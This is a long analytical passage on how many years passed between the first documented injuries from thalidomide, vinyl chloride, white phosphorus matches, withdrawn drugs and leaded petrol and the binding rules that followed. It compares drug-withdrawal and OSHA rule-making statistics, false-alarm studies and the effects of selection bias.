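The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957 and advertised it as completely harmless. Mice survived enormous doses mainly because they absorbed little of the drug, but the company had not measured how much reached the blood. Nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before it went on sale. *The History of Thalidomide*, which defends animal testing against its critics, points out that researchers had tested another new sedative on breeding rats by 1954.

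Thalidomide's nerve damage came to light before its birth defects. In October 1959 the neurologist R. Voss told Grünenthal about three patients who had developed nerve damage after a year on the drug. The company replied that it knew of no such side effects, although doctors and pharmacists had been reporting tingling and abnormally cold hands and feet since April. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases, and Grünenthal had to move towards prescription-only sales.

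The birth defects are harder to date. The first affected child was born in December 1956 to the wife of a Grünenthal employee who had brought home free samples. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist described a baby with phocomelia, in which the long bones of the limbs are short or missing, but did not trace it to thalidomide until 1965. Neither case counts as the first documented injury, because nobody connected either with the drug at the time. The Sydney obstetrician William McBride made that connection in June 1961, after delivering three babies with similar deformities in five weeks. Thalidomide was the only drug in the mothers' case notes, and on 13 June McBride persuaded the hospital to stop using it.

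German doctors took five months longer, partly because of a false report. By August 1961 the paediatrician H. Weicker had collected 20 cases, and thalidomide was mentioned in five. But he had heard that the drug was widely used in the United States, where there was no such epidemic, so he dismissed it as the cause. In November another paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, began to suspect thalidomide and told Weicker, who went back through the records and found 34 cases in which the mother had taken it. Lenz wrote to Grünenthal on 16 November, and by the end of the month the company was withdrawing the drug.

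Some experts still doubted in April 1962 that thalidomide caused birth defects, because some women who took it had healthy babies. The drug causes these defects only when taken at around 35 to 50 days of pregnancy, so women who started later could take it without harming the child. The doubters were convinced when the epidemic ended after the drug left the market.

### West Germany and the United States

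Thalidomide injured some 5,000 West German children, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who held up the American application, recalled in an account for the FDA that officials had found 17 affected children in the United States. About half of their mothers had obtained the drug abroad. The true number was probably somewhat higher, since doctors had handed out samples casually and nobody counted miscarriages.

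The 1938 law gave Kelsey the power to refuse the drug. A company had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had 60 days to object before approval became automatic. The thalidomide application, from the Merrell company of Cincinnati, arrived in September 1960. Kelsey's supervisors gave it to her because she was new and they expected a sleeping pill to be easy. She and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, all found problems. The chemistry was incomplete, nobody knew how well people absorbed the drug, and many of the doctors' reports read more like testimonials than studies. Merrell sent more material, which the reviewers also found inadequate.

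Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor describing nerve damage in four patients on thalidomide. If a few months of the drug could damage an adult's nerves, she reasoned, it might also harm a fetus exposed for much of a pregnancy. She asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe for pregnant women, but the company had studied only its use in late pregnancy. The nerve damage reports therefore helped protect American children from a different injury that nobody at the FDA yet knew about.

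This protection was incomplete. Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for trials, and had told some of them they need not bother much with records. The company's first warning letter, in December 1961, reached only some of them. The FDA did not get the full list of these doctors until 25 April 1962, about five months after the German withdrawal, and its inspectors then had to visit them one by one.

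As in 1938, a drug bill had been stuck in Congress for years. Kelsey recalled that the fighting over it "suddenly melted away" once the *Washington Post* published the story, and Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments in October 1962. The United States adopted this binding rule three years after Voss reported nerve damage and 16 months after McBride's discovery.

The Cato Institute (2024) disputes the common belief that the amendments were mainly meant to prevent more safety problems. It has a point, because the new requirement that companies prove their drugs worked would not have kept thalidomide, an effective sedative, off the market. But Kelsey thought the greatest change, under the law and the 1963 regulations, was that companies had to give the FDA safety evidence before testing a drug on people. The law also required patients' consent. Both changes directly addressed what had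 gone wrong among Merrell's 1,000 doctors.

West Germany took much longer. At the time of thalidomide, companies had only to register their medicines, according to *History*, an account by the German drug regulator BfArM. A 1976 law required them to prove that a drug was safe and effective before they could sell it. The law passed 15 years after the discovery of the birth defects and took effect in 1978, 17 years after the discovery. West Germany had also passed a drug law in 1961, but Kirk, in a book on the case, rejects the widespread view that thalidomide prompted it.

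The two countries make a better comparison than most because, as *The environments of reproductive and birth defects research* notes, their drug industries and science were otherwise similar. Kirk says the United States avoided the disaster because it had stricter law, a central agency and an unusually careful reviewer. The law alone would not have been enough, since a less suspicious reviewer could have approved thalidomide in 60 days. The Americans also benefited from reviewing the drug later. If Merrell had applied in 1957, Kelsey would have had no reports of nerve damage to read.

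### Vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make PVC, the plastic in many pipes, floors and cables. In January 1974 B. F. Goodrich announced that workers at its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of hepatic angiosarcoma, a liver cancer so rare that the first three cases at the plant could hardly be chance. Later that year the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for vinyl chloride in factory air from 500 parts per million to 1, effective April 1975.

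A binding rule came less than a year after the announcement, but about 25 years after the first documented injury from long-term exposure to vinyl chloride. That injury was liver inflammation, which a 1949 Soviet report described in 15 of 48 exposed workers, according to *Vinyl chloride*, a chapter by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues in a later European Environment Agency collection.

In 1954, only five years after that report, the American chemical manufacturers' association set a limit of 500 parts per million, which was far too lax. A company consultant later said the limit rested on one guinea pig experiment from the 1930s. In 1959 a toxicologist at Dow Chemical privately told Goodrich that this level would cause "appreciable injury" to full-time workers. Dow published its animal results in 1961, and its toxicologists recommended a limit of 50 parts per million. A professional body that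 set voluntary limits proposed the same figure in 1965 but put off the change after companies objected. For 20 years, a factory could meet the industry's standard while its workers breathed up to 500 times as much vinyl chloride as OSHA later allowed.

Goodrich's doctors also had direct evidence of injury. In 1964 John Creech, a physician at the company, found four workers with acro-osteolysis, a painful disease in which the bones at the fingertips dissolve. All four worked in the same area, and Creech suspected their working conditions. The disease can appear within one or two years of exposure, whereas the liver cancer takes about 20 (Falk and Steenland, *Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride*, 1998). Goodrich's medical director told a doctor at another plant to look for cases "as quietly as possible". American and European companies shared their findings with one another but not with regulators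 or workers. Goodrich researchers published 31 cases in 1967, but Creech later testified that the first draft had named vinyl chloride as the cause and that the final version did not.

Researchers failed to reproduce this bone disease in animals but found the first sign of cancer, as Duck, a scientist at BP, explained in *Vinyl chloride carcinogenesis* (1975). Cesare Maltoni then ran larger experiments near Bologna for European chemical companies. At a meeting in Washington in November 1972, American manufacturers learned that animals had developed liver and kidney cancers at 250 parts per million, half the permitted level. The companies had signed an agreement to keep the results secret.

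In January 1973 the government's research institute for workplace safety asked companies for everything they knew about the hazards of vinyl chloride. Industry representatives met officials that summer and did not mention Maltoni's findings, according to *Vinyl Chloride* (Sass, Castleman and Wallinga, 2005). The public learned of the danger only after the deaths in Louisville, 14 months after the Washington meeting.

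This account of the secrecy comes largely from critics of the industry. Sass, who worked for an environmental campaign group, and Castleman worked on both the European chapter and the 2005 article, and the two texts draw on the same collection of company documents. Price (2005) replied for the chemical industry in *Vinyl Chloride and U.S. EPA Research* and accused Sass and colleagues of misrepresentation. But Price's objections mainly concern a later government assessment of whether vinyl chloride causes other cancers, so they do little to weaken the account of 1972 and 1973.

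The 14 months of secrecy about cancer probably caused fewer deaths than the failure to lower the limit after 1961. Falk and Steenland report a median latency of 21 years in the first 64 cases, so a typical worker who fell ill in the 1970s had started in the 1950s. An international register had recorded 173 deaths by October 1993, with the peak between 1975 and 1979. The new limit came too late to prevent many of those deaths.

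By 1974 the animal results were ready, so evidence from people and animals became public at almost the same time. OSHA, founded only in 1971, could impose a limit, whereas earlier limits had been voluntary. Controls also turned out to be affordable. Industry spokesmen predicted plant closures, but virtually every American plant met the limit in under two years, mostly by containing the gas better, and sales kept growing.

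### White phosphorus matches

Manufacturers began putting white phosphorus in matches in the 1830s so that they would light on any rough surface. Its fumes destroyed the jawbones of match workers, many of whom were women and children. The Viennese doctor Friedrich Lorinser described this disease in 1845 and blamed phosphorus vapour. Because he identified the cause when he described the disease, faster science could have done little to shorten the wait for a ban.

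A substitute also existed by 1855, when a Swedish firm was making safety matches, which rely on red phosphorus, a far less poisonous form, on the side of the box. But they would light only on the box, and many customers preferred matches they could strike anywhere.

Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872 and Denmark in 1874, 27 and 29 years after Lorinser's paper. Neighbouring Sweden was a leading maker of safety matches, which probably made it easier for Finns and Danes to switch. Switzerland passed a ban in 1879, repealed it in 1882 amid smuggling and illegal manufacture, and reinstated it in 1898. That year two Frenchmen, Henri Sévène and Emile Cahen, patented a strike-anywhere match made with phosphorus sesquisulphide, a much safer compound. The Netherlands passed a ban in 1901 and Germany in 1903.

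Britain relied instead on regulating its factories. Parliament had brought match works under factory law in 1864, nineteen years after Lorinser's paper, but enforcement depended partly on firms reporting cases among their workers. In 1898 a court fined Bryant & May, the country's best-known match company, for concealing 17 cases. Opponents of a ban argued that Britain would lose its match export trade to foreign competitors.

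An international agreement could reduce that risk. Under the Berne Convention of September 1906, seven European countries agreed to ban the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. The import ban protected each country's factories from cheaper foreign matches at home, although they could still lose customers in countries that had not signed. Britain stayed out at first, then passed its own ban in 1908, 63 years after Lorinser's paper. The ban took effect in 1910.

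American states faced the same problem, because a state that acted alone would have put its factories at a disadvantage. Congress doubted that it had the constitutional power to ban manufacture within a state. The Diamond Match Company, the largest American producer, held the US patent on sesquisulphide matches, so its rivals could not easily switch. In 1910 a federal investigation by the economist John Andrews found more than 100 cases of the disease. Diamond gave up its patent in 1911, and in April 1912 Congress taxed white phosphorus matches at two cents per hundred, which was enough to drive them off the market.

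Finland and Denmark banned white phosphorus without having a safer strike-anywhere match, so a perfect substitute was not essential. The Swiss repeal suggests that a ban was hard to sustain without one, and several of the larger countries acted only after 1898. Fear of competition plausibly explains the remaining delay in Britain and the United States. But the new match, the publicity about injured workers and the Berne Convention all came within about ten years, so we cannot tell from the dates alone which mattered most.

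### Comparing the lags

The table shows the number of years from the first documented injury of each kind to the year a government adopted the rule. Several rules took effect a year or two after adoption.

| Injury | First documented | Binding rule | Lag in years | What differed from the slow cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by Elixir Sulfanilamide | 1937 | US drug law, 1938 | Under 1 | Death within weeks; one product; bill already pending |
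| Nerve damage from thalidomide | 1959 | US drug law, 1962 | 3 | Evidence from abroad; bill already pending |
| Birth defects from thalidomide | 1961 | US drug law, 1962 | 1 | Unusual, visible injury; bill already pending |
| Birth defects from thalidomide | 1961 | West German licensing law, 1976 | 15 | Unusual, visible injury; drug already withdrawn |
| Liver inflammation from vinyl chloride | 1949 | US workplace limit, 1974 | 25 | Little: companies kept evidence private |
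| Liver cancer from vinyl chloride | 1974 | US workplace limit, 1974 | Under 1 | Very rare cancer; animal results ready; new regulator |
| Jaw disease from white phosphorus | 1845 | Finnish ban, 1872 | 27 | Cause known at once; safety matches available |
| Jaw disease from white phosphorus | 1845 | British ban, 1908 | 63 | Cause known at once; fear of foreign competition |
| Jaw disease from white phosphorus | 1845 | US tax, 1912 | 67 | Cause known at once; patent on the substitute |

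An average of these lags would be meaningless, because the cases are famous partly for how quickly or slowly governments acted. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of any one lag. The sulfanilamide elixir killed people within weeks, came from a single company and appeared while a bill was pending, and any of these could explain why the law passed quickly.

Comparisons within one case are more useful because fewer things differ. The same industry made vinyl chloride throughout the 1960s and 1970s, yet ten years of evidence about bone disease led to no binding limit, while the liver cancers led to one within months. Latency cannot explain the difference, because the cancer took far longer to appear than the bone disease. At least three explanations remain: the cancer was fatal, newspapers reported it, and OSHA had opened in the meantime.

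A single case can still disprove a general rule. The response to vinyl chloride after 1974 was fast once the cause was clear, even though the disease had a latency of 20 years. White phosphorus injuries were visible and had a known cause, yet they continued for more than 60 years before a government banned the product. A disaster does not always get a waiting bill passed quickly, though the two American drug laws might suggest that it does. Dinitrophenol was killing and blinding people while the 1933 bill was before Congress, but those deaths and injuries did not get it passed.

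## Statistics and case collections: what many hazards show together

Famous cases such as thalidomide and asbestos show how short or long the lag can be, but finding the usual lag requires measuring it the same way across many hazards. Medicines are the easiest hazards to count, because doctors publish reports of side effects and regulators record which drugs leave the market.

### Drugs that left the market after deaths

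Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs to which deaths have been attributed*, searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, journals and reference books for medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn since 1950. They found 407 and kept the 95 for which deaths were cited as a reason for withdrawal. They measured the lag from the first published report of a death to the first withdrawal in any country.

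Of the 81 drugs launched after 1950, 31 (38%) left the market within a year of the first reported death, 12 (15%) in the second year and 38 (47%) later. The longest delay among all 95 drugs was 56 years, for the sedative phenobarbital. A doctor reported a death in 1929, and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1985.

Newer drugs had their first reported death sooner after launch. Better reporting systems may explain this, and so may the larger number of patients who now take each new drug. But the time from that report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten over 60 years, even though the list was biased toward short times for newer drugs. A drug launched in 2005 could enter a list ending in 2013 only if it was withdrawn within eight years of launch.

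Regulators and companies usually acted on weak evidence. In 79 of the 95 cases (83%), they had only case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients. A case report has no comparison group, so it can rarely show whether the patient would have died anyway. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that regulators may have delayed some decisions while waiting for further studies. If so, they usually still had no better evidence when the drug was withdrawn.

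Some of these withdrawals may therefore have been mistakes, and experts still argue about several of them. Later events supported other withdrawals. After New Zealand removed the asthma drug fenoterol from sale, asthma deaths there fell markedly.

The researchers also had no data on steps that come before withdrawal, such as label warnings, so patients may have had some protection long before a drug was withdrawn. Withdrawals can be reversed, and countries can differ on whether to withdraw a drug at all. The first report of a death linked to the painkiller metamizole came in 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with a changed label.

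### Why overdose deaths took longer to count

Twelve of the 95 drugs left the market because people had died after taking too much. On average, these withdrawals came 13 years after the first reported death, compared with 4 years when patients had died at normal doses.

Doubt about the cause probably doesn't explain the delay. Ten of the drugs were sedatives or similar medicines, and doctors understood that an overdose could kill by stopping a person's breathing. These deaths were easier to attribute to a drug than most side effects are, yet withdrawal took three times as long.

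Blame may have been part of the reason, although Onakpoya and colleagues did not test this. People readily suspect the drug when a patient dies at the prescribed dose, but after an overdose the company can reply that its product is safe if people follow the instructions. Doctors can then treat each death as one person's mistake or suicide, and the natural response is to warn patients more firmly. Deaths can accumulate for years before anyone asks whether a less dangerous drug would do the same job. Early X-ray doctors similarly blamed burns on unusually sensitive patients and cancers on careless colleagues.

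But regulators also have a legitimate reason for the difference. They have to weigh the deaths against the benefit to everyone who takes the drug correctly, and that balance is usually better for a drug that kills only in overdose. The comparison is also fragile because it rests on 12 drugs. The 1929 phenobarbital death was a poisoning, and if the researchers counted that drug among the 12, the average for the other 11 is only about 9 years, though that is still more than twice as long as for deaths at normal doses. The figures are good evidence that the lags differed, but only weak evidence that blame was the cause.

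### Are withdrawals getting faster?

The same team then looked at harmful reactions of every kind. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found a median of 6 years between the first published report of a reaction and the drug's first withdrawal. About a quarter of the drugs were withdrawn within a year, and about a quarter took 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was 3 years.

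A smaller study seems to contradict the finding that withdrawals have not become reliably faster. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Worldwide withdrawal of medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, examined 40 drugs that had been withdrawn from every country where they were sold. The median lag was one year, the range was 0 to 43 years, and the researchers concluded that the lag had shortened over time.

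| Drugs studied | Lag ends with | Length of lag | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 withdrawn over deaths | First withdrawal in any country | Average of 4 years at normal doses, 13 after overdoses | No consistent change |
| 462 withdrawn over any harmful reaction | First withdrawal in any country | Median of 6 years | Shorter overall, but no consistent change for drugs launched after 1960 |
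| 40 withdrawn worldwide | Withdrawal in every country of sale | Median of 1 year | Shorter, but not steadily |

The selection of drugs in the smaller study explains much of the conflict. It included only drugs that were withdrawn worldwide, which excluded drugs like metamizole that some countries banned and others kept. Manufacturers began 28 of the 40 withdrawals, and a company that has given up on a product can stop selling it everywhere at once. In 39 cases, the worldwide withdrawal came within a year of the first national one.

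The smaller study also contains little data on earlier decades, because only one of the 71 withdrawals between 1950 and 1979 was worldwide, compared with about 14% from 1980 onwards. When Onakpoya and colleagues measured the lag to the first withdrawal anywhere, as they had in the two larger studies, they again found no consistent change. The first decision to withdraw a drug has therefore not become reliably faster, but it is now more likely to apply worldwide.

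In the larger review, more than 80% of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half across the whole period. But most countries took no part in any given withdrawal. Of the 462 drugs, 179 were withdrawn in only one country. African countries withdrew about one drug each on average, and European countries about six, so Onakpoya and colleagues think harmful drugs probably stay on sale longer in Africa.

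### How long a workplace standard takes to write

Regulating a workplace hazard often requires writing a new rule, whereas withdrawing a drug cancels an existing permission. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, measured how long writing such rules takes. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the 58 significant standards that OSHA, the agency that cut the vinyl chloride limit in 1974, issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took an average of 93 months, or nearly eight years, with a range of 15 months to 19 years.

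This measure starts when OSHA first announces that it is working on a standard, which may be long after the first documented injury. OSHA's 1986 asbestos standard counts as having taken 2.6 years, although American insurers had been refusing to insure asbestos workers since at least 1918. The average also leaves out unfinished standards, such as one on silica dust that OSHA began in 1997 and was still writing in 2012.

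Standards that OSHA completed in the 1980s took 70 months on average, compared with 118 months for those completed in the 1990s and 91 for those completed in the 2000s. Officials and outside experts blamed delays on procedural steps that Congress and presidents had added since 1980, changes in political priorities, and courts that demanded more evidence from OSHA than from most agencies. A rule on injuries from repetitive and awkward work, for instance, occupied nearly 50 of OSHA's standards staff, when a typical project had five people. Other standards had to wait, and Congress then cancelled the rule.

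Even so, nobody can fully explain some of the delays. The 19-year case was a standard for scaffolds on building sites. Safety+Health's *A delayed process* quotes GAO official Revae Moran as saying the reasons were "not documented anywhere".

Deadlines may have sped up the standards. Congress or the courts set deadlines for nine of them, and these took 55 months on average, while the other 49 took about 100. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deadlines, because Congress also let OSHA skip some of the usual steps for at least three of the nine. Lawmakers may also have set deadlines mainly for rules that already had strong support.

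Standards that OSHA issued quickly often failed in court, at least in part. The 15-month standard set limits for hundreds of air contaminants at once, and a federal court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk. OSHA can also issue an emergency standard that takes effect immediately, but must replace it with a permanent one within six months. It issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or overturned at least part of five.

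One of the five was a lower asbestos limit in 1983. OSHA estimated that six months under the new limit would eventually prevent at least 80 deaths. The court thought this projection too uncertain to prove a grave danger within those six months. Asbestos disease takes decades to appear, so OSHA could offer only a projection. The agency that regulates mines had issued five emergency standards since 1987 without a legal challenge. It faces a looser test in court and has only one industry to understand.

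### The "Late lessons" volumes

The European Environment Agency's two "Late lessons" volumes cover a much wider range of hazards, but they are collections of histories rather than statistical samples. The first, published in 2001, has 14 case studies, including Lambert's on radiation and Gee and Greenberg's on asbestos. In the preface, the agency describes its subjects as "well-known hazards". The second, from 2013, adds cases such as leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, and tobacco smoke, and also covers newer technologies whose risks were still uncertain.

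The European Environment Agency chose the second volume's topics on the advice of its editors, an advisory board, its scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental health scientists. The academy's founders included Irving Selikoff and Cesare Maltoni, who had exposed many of the dangers of asbestos and vinyl chloride. The agency then looked for authors who already knew each case well. Such authors can find documents that an outsider would miss, but some had taken a side in the disputes they described.

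To limit bias, the agency gave contributors a common set of questions and sent their chapters to other experts for review. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency also asked contributors to the first volume to judge past decisions by the "spirit of the times" and not with hindsight. These steps could not make the choice of hazards representative.

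In its summary of the second volume, PreventionWeb counts five stories about the benefits of a quick response, so not every case is a failure. Meynen (2013), in *Late lessons from early warnings hard facts soft conclusions*, called the volume a must-read but objected to studying each hazard in a separate chapter.

The first volume ends with 12 lessons, including to monitor health over the long term, to use the knowledge of ordinary people as well as specialists, and to act on reasonable grounds for concern without waiting for more analysis. This advice sounds sensible given the histories of asbestos and radium, but following it could lead governments to restrict something harmless. The agency needed to look at false alarms to find out how often that happens.

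### Were the false alarms really false?

The editors of the first volume found no suitable false alarms, even after asking industry representatives for examples. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) later searched more thoroughly for *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collecting 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms and checking each against the scientific literature. Hansen and Tickner reported the results in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the agency's second volume.

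They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met this definition.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government had acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
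| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were American fears about a maize disease, irradiated food and swine flu. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The disease affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The programme cost more than $100 million, and the government paid another $83 million in compensation.

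Only the saccharin and irradiated food warnings are false alarms in the narrower sense used here, because the other two did not lead to restrictions. The swine flu warning led to a vaccination campaign, and the maize warning led the government to have farmers plant more maize.

Hansen and colleagues required much stronger evidence to declare an alarm false than to leave the question open. Proving something harmless can take decades, and they left 32 cases unsettled. If later research cleared all 32, false alarms would rise to 36 of 88, or 41%.

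Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also challenged the 28 "real" risks. He argued that Hansen and colleagues sometimes accepted a statistical association as proof of cause, or treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. Under such loose criteria, he said, even a nonexistent risk could count as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

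The count also depends on how Hansen and Tickner defined a false warning. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, vaccination rates in Britain fell, and large studies later found no link. They left this case out because no government had restricted the vaccine. That is reasonable in a study of regulation, but it means the count misses harm from false warnings that the public acted on without government restrictions.

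Sceptics of regulation read the same history differently. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* treats the 1959 American cranberry scare and the 1989 American scare over Alar, a chemical growers used on apples, as typical unfounded scares. Hansen and Tickner classed the cranberry case as unsettled and Alar as a choice between two risks.

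Cox's criticisms cast doubt on the total of "four out of 88". Even a correct total would not give the false-alarm rate, because the 88 cases are the ones that critics chose to complain about, and nobody counted all the regulations they chose from. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings, but neither they nor the agency drew a sample that could establish this.

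### How famous disasters distort the average

Selection bias means choosing cases in a way that affects the answer, and it can mislead even when every date is correct. Suppose ten technologies each injure 100 people a year until a government brings in a binding rule, and only those that injure more than 1,000 people become famous.

| Cases | Years from first documented injury to binding rule | Average | Median |
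|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 14, 30, 40 | 10 | 3 |
| The three famous ones | 14, 30, 40 | 28 | 30 |

A historian who studied only the famous disasters would report an average lag of 28 years. The average for all the technologies is 10 years, and half of them had a rule within three years. The historian's estimate would be too high even if every case were described correctly, because the seven technologies with early rules never injured enough people to become famous, and so their short lags would be left out.

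Real collections are less uniform, because some hazards injure far more people each year than others. A few cases, such as Elixir Sulfanilamide, are famous for a quick response. But the "Late lessons" volumes consist mostly of warnings that governments ignored, so the lags in them are probably longer than usual.

The drug studies may have the opposite bias, because they include only drugs that were eventually withdrawn. Onakpoya and colleagues note that fewer than 2% of the drugs approved in the United States between 1950 and 2011 were. Many drugs with reported deaths should stay on the market because they save more people than they harm. The median of 6 years therefore covers only the withdrawn drugs, and is weak evidence of how long patients usually wait for protection.

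A fairer sample would start with warnings and follow each one, whatever the outcome. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which the sociologist Allan Mazur did nearly this with 31 warnings about technology that had caused public controversy in the United States between 1948 and 1971. He used later evidence to judge which had been right. An earlier researcher had picked the warnings for the controversy and not for the outcome, so the sample could include false alarms as well as disasters. But it could not include dangers the public had not yet noticed, and a similar list for Britain in 1910 would probably have left out asbestos.

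## Why the lag varied: explanations tested against the cases

Britain banned white phosphorus matches 63 years after a doctor identified the disease they caused, but the United States tightened its drug law within nine months of the first deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide. At least nine explanations could account for such differences. One way to test each is to state it as a claim that could be false, then look for a case that fits it and one that doesn't. A single contrary case can't refute the weaker claim that a factor usually shortens or lengthens the lag, and about ten cases are too few to test that claim properly.

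### The injury: latency, attribution and measurement

If latency, the delay between exposure and disease, explains the lag, diseases that take longer to appear should also take longer to regulate. The elixir and asbestos fit this explanation, but vinyl chloride contradicts it. Its slow-developing liver cancer led to a binding limit within months, while its faster-developing bone disease did not. Latency better explains why Britain kept its weak asbestos rules for so long than why it adopted them so late, because the delay hid the rules' failings for decades.

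A rare disease with one main cause ought to bring protection sooner than a common disease with many causes. British compensation for asbestos diseases is a good test because the mineral and the country were the same. Mesothelioma, which is rare, became compensable six years after the main evidence appeared, while lung cancer, which smoking also causes, took 30 years. Match workers' jaw disease is an exception, because it was just as distinctive and its cause was known from 1845, but protection still came slowly. Overdose deaths are another exception, because doctors could easily attribute them but the drugs took longer to leave the market.

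Only some norms need a unit of measurement. Radiation experts set a dose limit six years after agreeing on the roentgen, and a limit for radium in the body four years after Robley Evans published a reliable way to measure it. But Britain's 1931 asbestos rules set no numerical limit, and a rule against dial painters putting brushes in their mouths required no instrument.

### Did it matter who was hurt?

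Prominent or well-organised victims did not consistently get protection sooner. Doctors injured by X-rays had their own journals and societies, and German radiologists adopted a professional rule within 14 years. But X-ray workers waited 38 years for a dose limit, twice as long as the dial painters, who were mostly young factory workers. The painters had the advantage that physicists had been learning to measure radiation for a quarter of a century before the painters fell ill. The children harmed by thalidomide had no organisation when Congress acted.

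The history of lead paint suggests that children can benefit when organised workers face the same hazard. In 1892 an Australian doctor linked the paint to poisoning in ten children. By 1934, according to *Round and Round It Goes*, nine countries and the Australian state of Queensland had banned or restricted it on the basis of the existing medical literature. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of the second "Late lessons" volume, instead credit rules made for house painters with protecting children. The United States did not ban lead paint indoors until 1971. By then companies that sold lead had dominated American research on lead for decades, mainly because of a dispute over its use in petrol.

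### Leaded petrol and the burden of proof

Leaded petrol is a test of whether company control of evidence causes delay. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engine "knock", which happens when petrol ignites too early. Treating a gallon cost a penny. According to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), the company's chemist Thomas Midgley calculated that the company could earn about $36 million a year. The sellers called the additive "ethyl" and kept the word "lead" out of their advertising.

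Everyone involved knew lead was a poison. In 1922 the US Public Health Service asked whether the additive would endanger the public. Midgley replied that the company had considered this seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Sales began in February 1923.

Workers who made the concentrated additive started dying that September, but few outsiders noticed until October 1924, when five men died within a week after working at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. The victims hallucinated, and some had to be put in straitjackets. At a press conference, Midgley poured the liquid over his hands and blamed the workers for ignoring instructions. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales. The bans came within weeks of the first publicised deaths, one of the shortest lags to a binding rule in any of these cases, but they did not last.

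General Motors had already paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, under a contract that gave the industry control over publication. The Bureau released its reassuring results the day after the fifth death. Alice Hamilton, the Harvard expert who also helped the dial painters, objected that the researchers had ventilated the cages well and kept lead dust from building up.

In May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive. Industry representatives argued that the additive was essential to progress, that the workers who died had been careless and that nobody had shown any harm to motorists. Several doctors wanted it withheld until someone showed it was safe. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some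 animals had died in experiments.

Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that 27 months of public use of leaded petrol would have revealed any poisoning. He was a paid consultant to Ethyl, and had privately agreed with a colleague who thought lead did not belong in the human body. Twenty-seven months was far too short to detect slow poisoning, just as five years was too short to detect asbestosis. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the harm would grow so gradually that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before the government noticed.

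The conference ended after less than seven hours. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers for seven months. In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might be more harmful and said the research must continue, but the Public Health Service did not continue it. Ethyl accepted a recommended maximum of three cubic centimetres of additive per gallon, and for about 40 years the industry paid for almost all research on the subject.

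Most of that research came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, who ran a university laboratory that Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont had paid for. Kehoe held that people absorb lead naturally, that the body can cope with it, that it is harmless below a threshold, and that the public was far below it. To show that lead in the body was natural, Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant and found lead in both groups. Critics pointed out that the whole plant was contaminated. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City, found lead in them too, and concluded that it must be a normal part of human life. But the farmers had also been exposed, through lead in their food and utensils.

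In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, Nriagu (1998) argues that Kehoe's demand for hard evidence of harm let the lead industry regulate itself. Asking for data is reasonable, but the companies that asked for it also decided which studies to fund.

Kehoe's threshold also shows that a measurable standard can lengthen a lag. Kehoe put the danger level at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. In the mid-1970s American children under six averaged 16.5, which looked safe by that standard. Later researchers found damage to children's intelligence at about 5, less than a third of that average.

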